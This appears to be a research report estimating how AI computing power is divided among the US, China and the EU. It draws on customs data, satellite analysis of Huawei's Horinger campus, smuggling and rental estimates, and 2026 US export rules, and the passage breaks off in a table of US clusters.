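Customs records can show where chips are without identifying who bought them. The method works because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, as 何 explains. Packaging joins the finished silicon to its memory. A chip for a data centre in Virginia or Frankfurt has to leave Taiwan, and customs officials record its value, its product code and the countries involved each time it crosses a border. Chips that Huawei and other companies make in China for Chinese buyers don't cross a border, so Epoch AI adds an estimate of Chinese production.

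Epoch AI used this method to estimate shares of 72% for the United States and about 10% for China since 2022, which it published in a summary in October 2026. The American share of 78% for the first half of 2026 and China's 18% by number of chips come from 何's news report on the findings. These two figures are slightly less reliable because the report wrongly describes Epoch AI as part of the University of Washington.

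EPIC and IDEAS Research Institute's *AI Competitiveness Tracker* (2026), a website that compares Europe with other economies, puts the 27 EU countries' share of the world's AI computing power at 5.1%, using data retrieved in late November 2026. Its shares for the United States (72%) and China (9.9%) match Epoch AI's, so the EU figure almost certainly comes from the same database. These are shares of computing power, although a chart on the site presents them as shares of "every 100 AI chips in the world".

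| Share of world total | Basis and unit | Period | United States | China | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total acquired | Location, computing power | 2022 to 2026 | 72% | 9.9% | 5.1% |
| New additions | Location, computing power | First half of 2026 | 78% | n/a | n/a |
| Number of chips | Location, chip count | 2022 to 2026 | n/a | 18% | n/a |
| Total acquired | Owner, computing power | End of 2025 | 71 to 95% | just over 5% | n/a |

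The United States has about 7 times as much AI computing power as China and 14 times as much as the EU when chips are counted by location. The EU's share is very close to the 4.8% in the list of known clusters from about May 2025. This match is a little surprising because the list's bias towards public supercomputers should have inflated the EU's share. The list may also have missed many foreign-owned sites in Europe, which could have offset that bias.

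The tracker can also be used to estimate totals in H100e. It lists 58,000 H100e per million people for the United States and 3,100 for the EU, or roughly 20 million and 1.4 million H100e for populations of about 340 million and 450 million. The world total would be about 27 million and China's about 2.7 million. Sales data give a world total of 20 to 22 million at the end of 2025, which would have passed 30 million by the middle of 2026 at the growth rates Epoch AI reports. The two methods agree fairly well, but the customs total seems somewhat low. Chips still in server factories could explain some of the shortfall, and customs data may also miss some chips.

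At recent growth rates, deliveries in the first half of 2026 made up about 40% of everything delivered since 2022. If 78% of those deliveries and 72% of the total by the end of June went to the United States, the US share at the end of 2025 was about 68%. The hyperscalers' 71% share at that date was slightly larger than the share located in the United States, which is only possible because they own so much computing power in other countries.

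### What trade records can miss

Customs product codes are too broad to identify AI chips. Officials classify most AI chips as computer parts, and 3DTested's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* notes that the codes alone can't distinguish an AI server from a cheap laptop. Data on complete computers can also mislead. China accounted for about 40% of trade in data-processing machines in 2024, according to World Trade Atlas (2026), a website that analyses trade data, but most of that trade has nothing to do with AI. The Federal Reserve tracks "AI-related imports", but this kind of series is better for showing a surge in spending than for counting chips.

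Country of origin and price can help researchers pick out AI servers in customs records. Tom's Hardware reports that Taiwanese companies such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron make most AI servers, and a server with eight AI chips costs far more than an ordinary one. But some widely used trade data make origin hard to identify. The BACI database, for example, includes Taiwan in "Other Asia".

Even when a shipment is correctly identified, the researcher has only its dollar value and must convert that into computing power. At Epoch AI's prices, $1 million buys about 190 H100e of TPU v7s, 58 H100e of B300s or 12 H100e of H20s. A researcher who did not know which models were imported would therefore greatly overestimate China's computing power in the years when it mostly bought H20s, and underestimate that of a country that imports many TPUs. Whole servers make the conversion harder still, because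 an H100 server sells for about 38% more than the eight chips inside it.

Chips can also cross several borders before they reach a data centre. If a company sends 1,000 chips from Taiwan to a server factory in Mexico and the finished servers go to Texas, adding up all imports counts the same chips twice. Subtracting each country's exports from its imports avoids this, but only if both sides record the goods under codes that the researcher has included. Chips can easily be missed in chip trade data once they are built into other products. *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, found that the United States reported importing just $40 billion in chips in 2023, about 3% of world chip imports. Together with domestic production, that could account for only half of the chips it used. Many of the rest presumably arrived inside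 finished products. A researcher who counted only loose chips would miss most American AI servers, so server imports must be counted too.

Hong Kong causes a similar problem because the United Nations data treat it as separate from mainland China. AEI points out that a chip shipped between the two therefore counts as an export, which inflates the world total. To estimate China's share, researchers need to combine the two and remove the trade between them. Shipments between EU members also cancel out in the EU total, so it should be more reliable than the figure for any one member.

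Smuggling is the hardest case because someone involved has a reason to falsify the records. PBS's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* describes a case in which prosecutors said 74 servers had reached China, 50 through Indonesia, 16 directly and eight through Japan and then Hong Kong. A researcher who used only Taiwan's export records would assign those 50 to Indonesia. Chinese import records might show them correctly, because the importer isn't necessarily hiding anything from Chinese customs. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Epoch AI's Isabel Juniewicz found a mismatch of this kind. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

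The customs estimate of 10% for China probably includes most smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about 3% of the world's computing power at the end of 2025. Adding them to the 5% that Chinese companies had bought legally gives a little over 8%. Chips from Chinese designers other than Huawei, and purchases in 2026, could account for the rest of the 10%. If the 10% included no smuggled chips, China's true share would be as high as 13%, and the United States would have between 5 and 6 times as much computing power as China instead of 7. Neither share includes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

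The customs figures are therefore more reliable for the United States than for China or the EU. An error of 2 percentage points barely changes the US share of 72%, but it would change the EU's share by two-fifths. The method would become less reliable if chip companies moved packaging out of Taiwan, because a chip packaged in the United States for an American data centre might never appear in trade records.

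### Growth of the total and of additions

The sales data also give the growth of the world's AI computing power in H100e. Emberson's rate of 3.3-fold a year since 2022 is for the total, and You's rate of 2.5-fold a year since 2024 is for quarterly additions. In the 2023 surge, which only the first rate includes, quarterly additions grew roughly 6-fold, according to Epoch AI, as companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The total was still small, so each new year's deliveries were huge in comparison. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* provides figures for one later year. In 2025 the total tripled, while the amount added was 2.7 times the amount added in 2024. Those two numbers are enough to work out the growth in 2024, and to see what would happen if additions went on growing 2.5-fold a year:

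| Year | Added during the year | Total at the end of the year | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.74 | 1 | 3.9-fold |
| 2025 | 2 | 3 | 3-fold |
| 2026, if additions grow 2.5-fold | 5 | 8 | 2.7-fold |
| 2027, if additions grow 2.5-fold | 12.5 | 20.5 | 2.6-fold |

All amounts are multiples of the total at the end of 2024. The growth of the total falls towards 2.5-fold even though additions never slow down. Extending the 3.3-fold rate from the end of 2025 to the end of 2027 would give a total about 60% higher than the table's. The growth rate of additions is a better guide to the near future than the growth rate of the total, which describes the years since 2022.

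Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth in additions to computing power has slowed further since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant and could be a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips. Nvidia has started shipping its next generation, Rubin, but had not recorded any revenue from it by the end of its July 2026 quarter.

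## Measuring one site from satellite images: Huawei's Horinger campus

Customs records and sales figures show how much computing power a country has, but not how much of it is in one place. Researchers can use satellite images to estimate the size of a single data centre. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends them as independent verification, because analysts cannot rely on permits and company publications alone. Images are especially useful for China, where companies' announcements give little detail.

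In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) applied Epoch AI's version of the method to a Huawei campus near Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia. When work began in October 2023, China Daily's *Huawei cloud data center starts up in Hohhot* (2023) reported a plan for more than a million servers on 398 hectares. If each server held eight Ascend 910C chips, the campus would have about 6 million H100e, more than twice what the customs data imply for the whole of China in mid-2026. Cottier and Bye estimate that 81,000 H100e were running there in November 2026.

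### From cooling units to IT power

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so analysts can roughly estimate how much power a data centre's computers can use from its cooling equipment. AI data centres produce so much heat that most have large cooling units on the roof or beside the building. Analysts can count the fans on these units in the sharpest commercial images, where each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less. The Horinger buildings have cooling towers, which evaporate water, and air-cooled chillers, which are refrigeration units that blow heat into the air.

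Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database gives the formula:

IT power = heat removed per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Epoch AI uses a model based on the specifications of hundreds of products to predict how much heat a cooling unit can remove, given its type, its floor area and the number and size of its fans. The overhead is a number slightly above 1 that accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies. A Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives about 30 megawatts (MW) per tower, or 210.5 MW in total. The water flow through the towers listed in the site's permit converts to 212 MW.

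Most estimates are less accurate than that. According to the specifications, a unit's real capacity can be as little as half or as much as twice the prediction, depending on how the operator runs it. When Epoch AI could compare the model's results with another figure, they were between 77% and 118% of that figure, but Epoch AI had tuned the model partly on the same data. Epoch AI thinks 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Analysts can also misidentify equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

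The Horinger campus has a West, a South and a North zone, all with nearly identical three-storey buildings. Cottier and Bye excluded the North zone because it has so little cooling. In August 2026 one building there had three cooling towers and a few small chillers, and the one next to it had no visible cooling. Nothing had changed for at least six months, so Huawei was probably no longer installing cooling units. A rack of Nvidia's AI chips uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as an ordinary rack, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. The North zone therefore probably houses ordinary servers.

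That left two buildings in the West zone and two in the South, all apparently complete and with many cooling units. The model estimates their combined IT power at 286 MW. For sites not run by a hyperscaler, Epoch AI usually assumes that total power is 1.4 times IT power. On that assumption, the cooling units on the four buildings can remove between 286 and 400 MW of heat.

### Which buildings are running

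Cottier and Bye first checked that each building looked complete, with its cooling units, backup generators and car park in place and no construction under way. The generators are usually a row of diesel units beside the building, and few data centres would operate without them. A finished building can still stand idle for months while its owner installs servers.

The analysts then looked for signs of activity. Water vapour above a cooling tower means the tower is removing heat. Moving fans leave coloured "ghosts" in some images, because the satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment and the blades turn in between.

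These signs can show whether a building is running or just looks nearly finished. Epoch AI did not count Building 4 in March 2026 because it saw no vapour above the cooling towers and a crane still stood over the roof. An image from 12 May showed coloured ghosts on the fans and cars parked in front, and Epoch AI has counted the building since that date. The building could have started up several weeks before the image was taken.

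Epoch AI publishes running totals for the site, from which the contribution of each building follows:

| Building | Zone | Running by | IT power, allowing for empty racks | H100e (8-bit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | West | June 2025 | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| 4 | South | May 2026 | 45 MW | 22,000 |
| 5 | South | August 2026 | 83 MW | 40,000 |
| 2 | West | December 2026 (projected) | 46 MW | 23,000 |
| 6 | South | February 2028 (projected) | 135 MW | 37,000 |

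Building 2 is the only one of the four completed buildings with no sign of operation. The local government announced that the building had passed a completion step around 23 September 2026, and Epoch AI allowed three more months for Huawei to install the servers.

### From power to chips

The cooling at the Horinger campus could support 286 MW of IT power across four buildings if every rack were full. Epoch AI multiplies this by 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the Horinger New Area, the development zone around the campus. That gives about 216 MW, of which Building 2 accounts for 46 MW and the three buildings that are running account for 170 MW.

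When Epoch AI does not know how many chips a site has, it works the number out from the power:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power of one chip × 1.74)

The factor of 1.74 covers the ordinary processors, memory and networking that support each AI chip. Epoch AI uses this value for servers without Nvidia chips, although it comes from an Nvidia design. The published totals for Horinger work out to about 1.5 kilowatts per chip including this supporting equipment, or roughly 0.86 kilowatts for the chip alone.

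The images can't show which chips are inside, so Cottier and Bye inferred the type from Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's sales. They assumed that chips start running four months after they are sold, to allow time to assemble and install the servers. Building 1 was running by June 2025, so its chips would have been sold by about February, when Huawei was still selling the older 910B alongside the 910C. They therefore assumed that Building 1 has a mix of the two and that the later buildings have only 910Cs. The exact delay has little effect on the estimate for the whole site, because it mainly changes the mix in Building 1, which has less than a quarter of the site's computing power.

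The result is about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 Ascend 910Bs. The 910Cs provide nearly all the computing power:

105,000 × 0.76 = 79,800 H100e

That leaves about 1,200 of the published 81,000 H100e for the 910Bs, though their actual contribution could be somewhat larger or smaller because the chip counts are approximate.

The 90% interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, so the top is nearly four times the bottom. Most of this width probably comes from estimating power from cooling units. If 80% of power estimates are within a factor of 1.4, about 90% should be within a factor of 1.54, assuming the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. That alone would give a range of about 53,000 to 125,000. The share of racks in use is another large source of uncertainty, and it mostly lowers the bottom of the range. Filling every rack would raise the estimate only to 107,000, while using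 only half would cut it to 53,000.

Cottier and Bye checked the chip count against Huawei's total sales. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026, about four months before the third building was running. Horinger would have taken about 11% of them, which is plausible for one of Huawei's main sites. But the check would catch only a very large error, because the low and high ends of the interval imply shares of about a twentieth and about a fifth of all 910Cs, both of which are possible. The sales figure is also uncertain, since analysts' estimates for 2025 alone differ by a factor of two.

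### Comparison with Colossus 2

The largest known AI data centre is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put it at 1,112,000 H100e in August 2026, about 14 times Horinger's total. The ratio ranges from 8 to 31 across Horinger's 90% interval. The figures for both sites are based on peak 8-bit speed and count all the chips on the site, whoever uses them.

Nearly all of that uncertainty is on the Chinese side, because SpaceX disclosed its chips in the filing for its stock-market listing. The batches add up to about 440,000 Nvidia B200s and B300s, or 1.1 million H100e at 2.5 H100e each. Epoch AI used the cooling units at Colossus 2 only as a check.

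Colossus 2 had 5.6 times as much IT power as Horinger and got about 2.5 times as much computing power from each megawatt, which together give the factor of 14. A Huawei campus with as much IT power as Colossus 2, filled with 910Cs, would have only about 40% of its computing power. China's abundant electricity can make up for less efficient chips, but filling such a campus would also take about 630,000 910Cs, more than two-thirds of all those Huawei had sold by March 2026.

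By late November Epoch AI had raised its figure for Colossus 2 to 1,475,000 H100e, which is 18 times Horinger's. At least one Chinese site is larger than Horinger. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* puts that campus at 108,000 H100e, but Colossus 2 still has about 14 times as much computing power. The whole American fleet is about 7 times China's according to the customs data, which is about half the ratio between Colossus 2 and the VNET campus.

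Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100e in early 2028, when Building 6 should start up. It estimated the date by averaging the two years that earlier buildings on the campus took and the 550 days that a similar Huawei building in Wuhu took. Building 6 can reportedly hold 100,000 AI chips. Epoch AI assumes that these will be Ascend 950s, each equal to 0.5 H100e, and that 76% of the racks will be in use, so the building would add about 38,000 H100e.

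Between August 2026 and early 2028, the campus's IT power would double, but its computing power would grow by only about three-quarters because the Ascend 950 does less 8-bit arithmetic per megawatt than the 910C. The new building may be better at generating answers than its H100e figure implies, since Epoch AI expects it to use the version of the chip with faster memory. Colossus 2 should have 1.8 million H100e by early 2027, 13 times what Epoch AI projects for Horinger a year later. One report says Huawei could eventually expand the campus to 50 buildings, but Epoch AI has not confirmed this and leaves it out of the projection.

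### Undiscovered sites, mixed workloads and empty racks

Analysts can measure only the sites they have found. As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimates that its data-centre database covers 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a 90% interval of 30 to 79%. Sites below 100 MW are easy to miss, and some large ones look unremarkable from above. Amazon's standard buildings, for example, have no obvious cooling fans outside, but a data centre of this type can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips.

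Horinger has only about 3% of the computing power that the customs data imply for China, so analysts would have to find and measure dozens of sites to build a national total from satellite images. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) covers more than 1,000 data centres in China with over 24 gigawatts of capacity, including those that do no AI work. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi note that published estimates of the country's capacity differ by a factor of 15. Cottier and Bye searched the main Chinese hubs and found only two sites likely to match or exceed Horinger, but they could have missed others.

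Satellite images also show little about what the computers are doing. Huawei's documents describe servers at Horinger designed mainly for training and running large AI models, but the campus probably has many kinds of customers. If a fifth of the power in the running buildings went to ordinary servers, the estimate would fall to about 65,000 H100e. The buildings may not form a single cluster. Epoch AI treats buildings as one data centre if they are near each other, usually within 10 kilometres, and have the same operator or chip owner, whether or not a network connects them. A site's average power consumption is also typically 60 to 80% of capacity, according to Epoch AI, because of idle time and maintenance.

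Empty racks are harder to detect than idle buildings, because a cooling fan turns whether the racks inside are full or half empty. The 76% rate for Horinger is an average for the whole New Area, where other companies also have data centres, and Huawei's AI buildings could be much fuller or emptier. The rate also doesn't measure how full each rack is. Chinese officials calculate it by dividing the number of racks in use by the total, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *名词解释*, a glossary of data-centre terms, so a rack with one server could count the same as a full one.

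## Estimating smuggled chips and rented capacity

Sales records, customs data and satellite images can all miss computing power that Chinese developers use. Sales records list a smuggled chip under its first buyer, who is usually in another country. China's total also excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, whether chips are counted by location or by owner. Researchers have modelled smuggling in some detail but have only rough limits for rented capacity.

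### Two estimates of the same smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e for the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate covers chips physically moved into China in violation of American export controls. The median is about a third of China's total computing power at that date and close to what xAI had.

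A smuggled chip must leave a legal supply chain and then reach a user in China. Epoch AI calls these steps diversion and resale, and it estimates the total number of smuggled chips separately from the evidence on each. The same chips go through both steps, so adding the two estimates would count them twice.

To estimate diversion, Epoch AI listed cases from indictments and press investigations, leaving out attempts known to have failed. The cases add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, and two of them make up nearly 90% of the computing power. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, about 141,000 H100e. In the other, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 chips come to about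 111,000 H100e.

Not all of these chips necessarily reached China. Prosecutors specify only $510 million of Supermicro servers that did, although they also allege that most of the servers went there. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers arrived, and between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips. It takes off about another 20% for inaccurate reporting, then divides by the share of smuggling that it thinks has come to light, with a median of 25%. Using the middle of each range gives a simplified version:

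(106,000 + 55,000 + 30,000) × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000 H100e

The 30,000 figure covers all the smaller cases. The median estimate from Epoch AI's full diversion model is 530,000, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

The detection rate is the weakest part of the calculation. Epoch AI based it partly on the detection rates for tax evasion, about 25%, and corporate fraud, about 33%. It argues that chip smuggling is easier to detect than some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. It gives the range as 10 to 80% in its main text but 10 to 60% in a footnote. In the simplified calculation, a rate of 10% gives 1.5 million H100e and a rate of 80% gives 190,000, so this one guess accounts for nearly the whole interval. The result also depends on how many of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China, and would be about 430,000 if none did and 790,000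 if all did.

The resale estimate starts from the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal and dealers advertise them. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors in July 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops a month later. Epoch AI assumes that 38 to 150 vendors were active in 2024 and that each sold between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It also assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such dealers. Taking the middle of the first two ranges on a logarithmic scale gives:

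75 vendors × 1,560 chips ÷ 0.82 ≈ 143,000 chips in 2024

A few very large dealers can push the true total well above this figure. The Financial Times reported that one dealer sold almost $400 million of chips between April and July 2025, when the US government was blocking sales of the H20. Epoch AI allowed for much larger vendors in those months. Its median resale estimate for 2024 and 2025 combined is 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

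Epoch AI combines the models by averaging random draws from each, giving more weight to diversion because it has more cases with specific quantities. Some cases appear in both sets of evidence. The Financial Times found that dealers had sold over $1 billion of chips during the H20 ban, and some of those may be in the same Supermicro servers that prosecutors describe. Averaging avoids the double counting that would result from adding the two lists.

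Averaging the two models also narrows the interval, because a high draw from one often offsets a low draw from the other. This narrowing is justified only if the models' errors are largely independent, and both models depend partly on the same journalism, so the lower limit of 290,000 may be too high. Epoch AI considers it almost certain that the true total exceeds 300,000 H100e, but its diversion model alone implies roughly a one-in-five chance that the total is lower, assuming a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

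### Earlier estimates

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated smuggling in 2024. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk extended their work to 2025. Epoch AI compares their results with its own:

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100e (8-bit) | 90% interval, H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
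| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 | 312,000 | 176,000 to 565,000 |
| CNAS and ChinaTalk | Total to end of 2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 | 64,000 to 419,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 | 189,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Total to end of 2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

The yearly medians do not add up exactly to the totals because the distributions are skewed.

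Epoch AI's total is 23% higher than the earlier estimate in chips but 47% higher in H100e, because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers moved faster chips than the earlier estimate assumed. It estimates that 280,000 chips (480,000 H100e) were smuggled in 2025, and that about half of them were B200s or B300s. The Supermicro indictment and reporting on the Chinese market both support the assumption that these newer chips made up a large share.

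The similarity of these estimates is weak evidence that they are right. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took its 2024 vendor numbers from CNAS, so a mistake there would affect all three.

C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit networks, used trade records to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that reached Hong Kong or mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, half a percent of the sum in the Supermicro case. Any national total therefore depends mostly on assumptions about unidentified shipments.

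The estimates stop at the end of 2025. Extending the threefold growth between 2024 and 2025 to later years would be a mistake, because the H20 ban caused part of it. Investigators have also since disrupted several large smuggling operations, and the American government has loosened some controls on legal sales.

### The Malaysian trade gap

Comparing Chinese and Malaysian records of the server trade between the two countries provides a partial check. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz finds the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

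Trade partners' records normally differ somewhat, because import values usually include freight and insurance while export values do not, and because a server that leaves in December may arrive in January. These effects are usually far too small to produce a sixfold gap.

Trade through a third country could explain much more of the gap between export and import records. Importing countries generally record where goods were made, while exporting countries record the last destination they know of. If a Malaysian factory sells a server to a dealer in Singapore, who legally resells it to China, Malaysia records an export to Singapore and China records an import from Malaysia. The two customs services may also use different product codes for the same machine, for instance if one classifies it as a complete computer and the other as computer parts.

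Malaysia has large server factories, so this explanation is plausible. According to the market-research firm TrendForce (2025), the Taiwanese company Wiwynn began mass production at its plant in the state of Johor in 2023. Supermicro began shipping from new capacity there at the end of 2024, with output of up to 5,000 racks a month. If a rack of ordinary servers costs $200,000, about three months of that output would equal the whole $3.2 billion gap.

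Prices could help separate the two explanations. At Epoch AI's 2024 prices, a server with eight H100s costs about $310,000, many times as much as most ordinary servers, so a high average value per machine in China's records would point towards AI chips. Comparing Malaysia's reported exports to Singapore and Hong Kong with their reported imports from Malaysia would also help. Without such checks, the gap supports the claim that large-scale smuggling through Malaysia was possible, but it doesn't show how much took place.

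If the whole gap consisted of AI servers, it would represent roughly 80,000 H100e at the price of H100 servers, or 180,000 with the mix of chips in the Supermicro case. That is between an eighth and about a quarter of Epoch AI's median for all smuggling. The gap should not be added to that median, because the model may already cover the same shipments.

### Chinese rental of overseas compute

A Chinese company that cannot legally buy Nvidia's best chips can still rent time on them in another country, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. The customer sends its programs and data over the internet to chips in Malaysia, for example, and gets the results back. American rules generally allowed this until November 2026.

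Renting also avoids the markup on smuggled chips, which can cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI. A company that rents Nvidia chips can keep using software written for them and avoid the kind of trouble DeepSeek had with Huawei's chips.

The rented chips count towards China's used compute but not its hosted compute, because they stay in another country. Their owner, usually a cloud company, can rent them to someone else when the contract ends.

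A Chinese company can also own chips abroad through a subsidiary. These chips count as Chinese by owner and by use, but not by location. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), which runs export controls, confirmed in guidance dated 31 May 2026 that exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China. According to Quartz (2026), the question was whether subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia had acquired Nvidia's Blackwell chips without those licences.

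No reliable public total exists for rented capacity. Researchers could estimate it by subtracting the computing power available in China from what Chinese models need, but the interval for smuggled chips alone is 1.3 million H100e wide, so the result could be mostly error.

Megaspeed illustrates how much one provider could contribute. C4ADS cites press reports that it was Southeast Asia's largest importer of Nvidia hardware, with $4.6 billion of purchases. If the 86,000 chips Nvidia found at Megaspeed's sites had the same mix of models as the missing chips, they amounted to about 190,000 H100e. Rhodium Group says Megaspeed is under investigation for supplying Chinese customers, but the share of its chips those customers used is not public.

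The location data set a loose upper limit on how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad. According to the customs estimates, about 13% of the world's AI computing power is outside the United States, China and the EU, which is 2.9 million H100e out of a world total of about 22 million at the end of 2025. Chinese companies share this capacity with customers in Japan, India, Britain, the Gulf states and many other places. If they used a quarter of it, they would have had about 700,000 H100e, though they could also have rented capacity in the United States or Europe.

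A few hundred thousand H100e therefore seems plausible, but the evidence does not rule out 100,000 or a million. Rhodium Group's projections also imply a large amount, because the projected American lead in 2027 doubles if China has no remote access, smuggled chips or licensed H200s.

### The November 2026 rule and the Megaspeed listing

The US government restricted this kind of rental in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, took effect immediately on 19 November, while the bureau was still collecting comments. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.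 The bureau will decide on applications case by case.

The threshold is low, at 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Total processing performance is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s or 300 B200s, less than a thousandth of Colossus 2. When an operator links several data centres to work as one, the limit applies to their combined total.

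Data centres that already served such customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Those that continue without one may face export restrictions. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose products and posts. Chinese internet companies could therefore keep renting large numbers of chips for that purpose, and a count of all rented capacity would include chips that nobody is allowed to use to train a frontier model.

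The bureau also introduced a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent, including cloud companies, are exempt if suppliers meet reporting requirements. The limit on serving Chinese customers still applies to American cloud companies' data centres in these countries.

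The rule could reduce the compute China uses even if no chips move. If a Malaysian data centre replaced its Chinese customers with Indian ones, its chips would still be counted under the same location and owner. In early December 2026, existing providers were still within the 90-day period, so it was too early to measure the effect.

On 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six related or similar companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to its Entity List, a trade blacklist. Telecompaper's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary in chip crackdown* identifies one of them, Apex Enterprise Solutions, as a subsidiary of the Chinese internet company Alibaba. Suppliers need a licence to send these companies any item covered by American export rules, and officials will normally refuse to grant one.

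The listing does not show how many of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China. In the Federal Register notice, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), officials cite a "significant risk" of diversion but do not allege that any took place. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) reports that investigations in Singapore and the United States were continuing. Epoch AI's assumption that anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 chips reached China therefore still seems reasonable.

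### China's total with each addition

The alleged cases total nearly 300,000 H100e, about a quarter of what Chinese companies had bought legally or from domestic chipmakers by the end of 2025. Legal and domestic supply was therefore about 1.2 million H100e, and the table adds smuggled and rented capacity to this figure. The ratios in the last column use a US total of about 15 million H100e, because the customs data imply that 68% of the world total was located in the United States at that date.

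| What the total includes | Basis | China, H100e (8-bit) | Share of world total | US hosted compute ÷ China's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases and domestic chips | Owned | 1.2 million | 5.5% | 12.5 |
| Plus alleged smuggling cases only | Owned | 1.5 million | 6.7% | 10 |
| Plus all smuggling, low estimate | Owned | 1.5 million | 6.8% | 10 |
| Plus all smuggling, median | Owned | 1.9 million | 8.5% | 8 |
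| Plus all smuggling, high estimate | Owned | 2.8 million | 13% | 5.3 |
| Median smuggling plus 190,000 H100e rented | Used | 2.1 million | 9.3% | 7.3 |
| Median smuggling plus 700,000 H100e rented | Used | 2.6 million | 12% | 5.8 |

The smuggling rows are alternatives, each starting from 1.2 million, and should not be added together. The two rental figures are illustrations, one based on Megaspeed's known chips and the other on a quarter of the capacity outside the United States, China and the EU. The world total is the same in every row because it already includes all these chips. The ratios assume that Chinese companies rent outside the United States. Any chips they rented in the United States would have to be subtracted from the American figure.

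Smuggled chips could account for between a fifth and more than half of the computing power that Chinese companies owned. Including both smuggled and rented chips could reduce the estimated American lead from more than 12 times to about 6 times. The American government can cut off rented capacity much more easily than smuggled chips already in China, so the November rule would affect China's total more if the larger rental figure is correct.

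These additions apply only to a count based on legal purchases and domestic production. The customs estimate for mid-2026, about 2.7 million H100e in China, probably already includes most smuggled chips. Adding the median smuggling estimate of 660,000 H100e would raise it to about 3.4 million and wrongly reduce the American lead in chips located in each country from about 7 times to 6 times. Rented chips can still be added to the customs figure, but the total then measures the compute China uses, wherever it is located.

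## The United States: from Summit to Colossus 2

The largest known AI cluster in the United States has grown about 420-fold since 2019, when it was a government machine called Summit. In this table, the figures up to March 2025 come from Pilz and colleagues and those for Colossus 2 from Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026):

| Date | System | Owner | AI chips | H100e | Power | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
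| June 2019 | Summit | US government | 27,648 | 3,500 | 13 MW | $200 million |
| June 2022 | Frontier | US government | 38,000 | 14,600 | 40 MW | $600 million |
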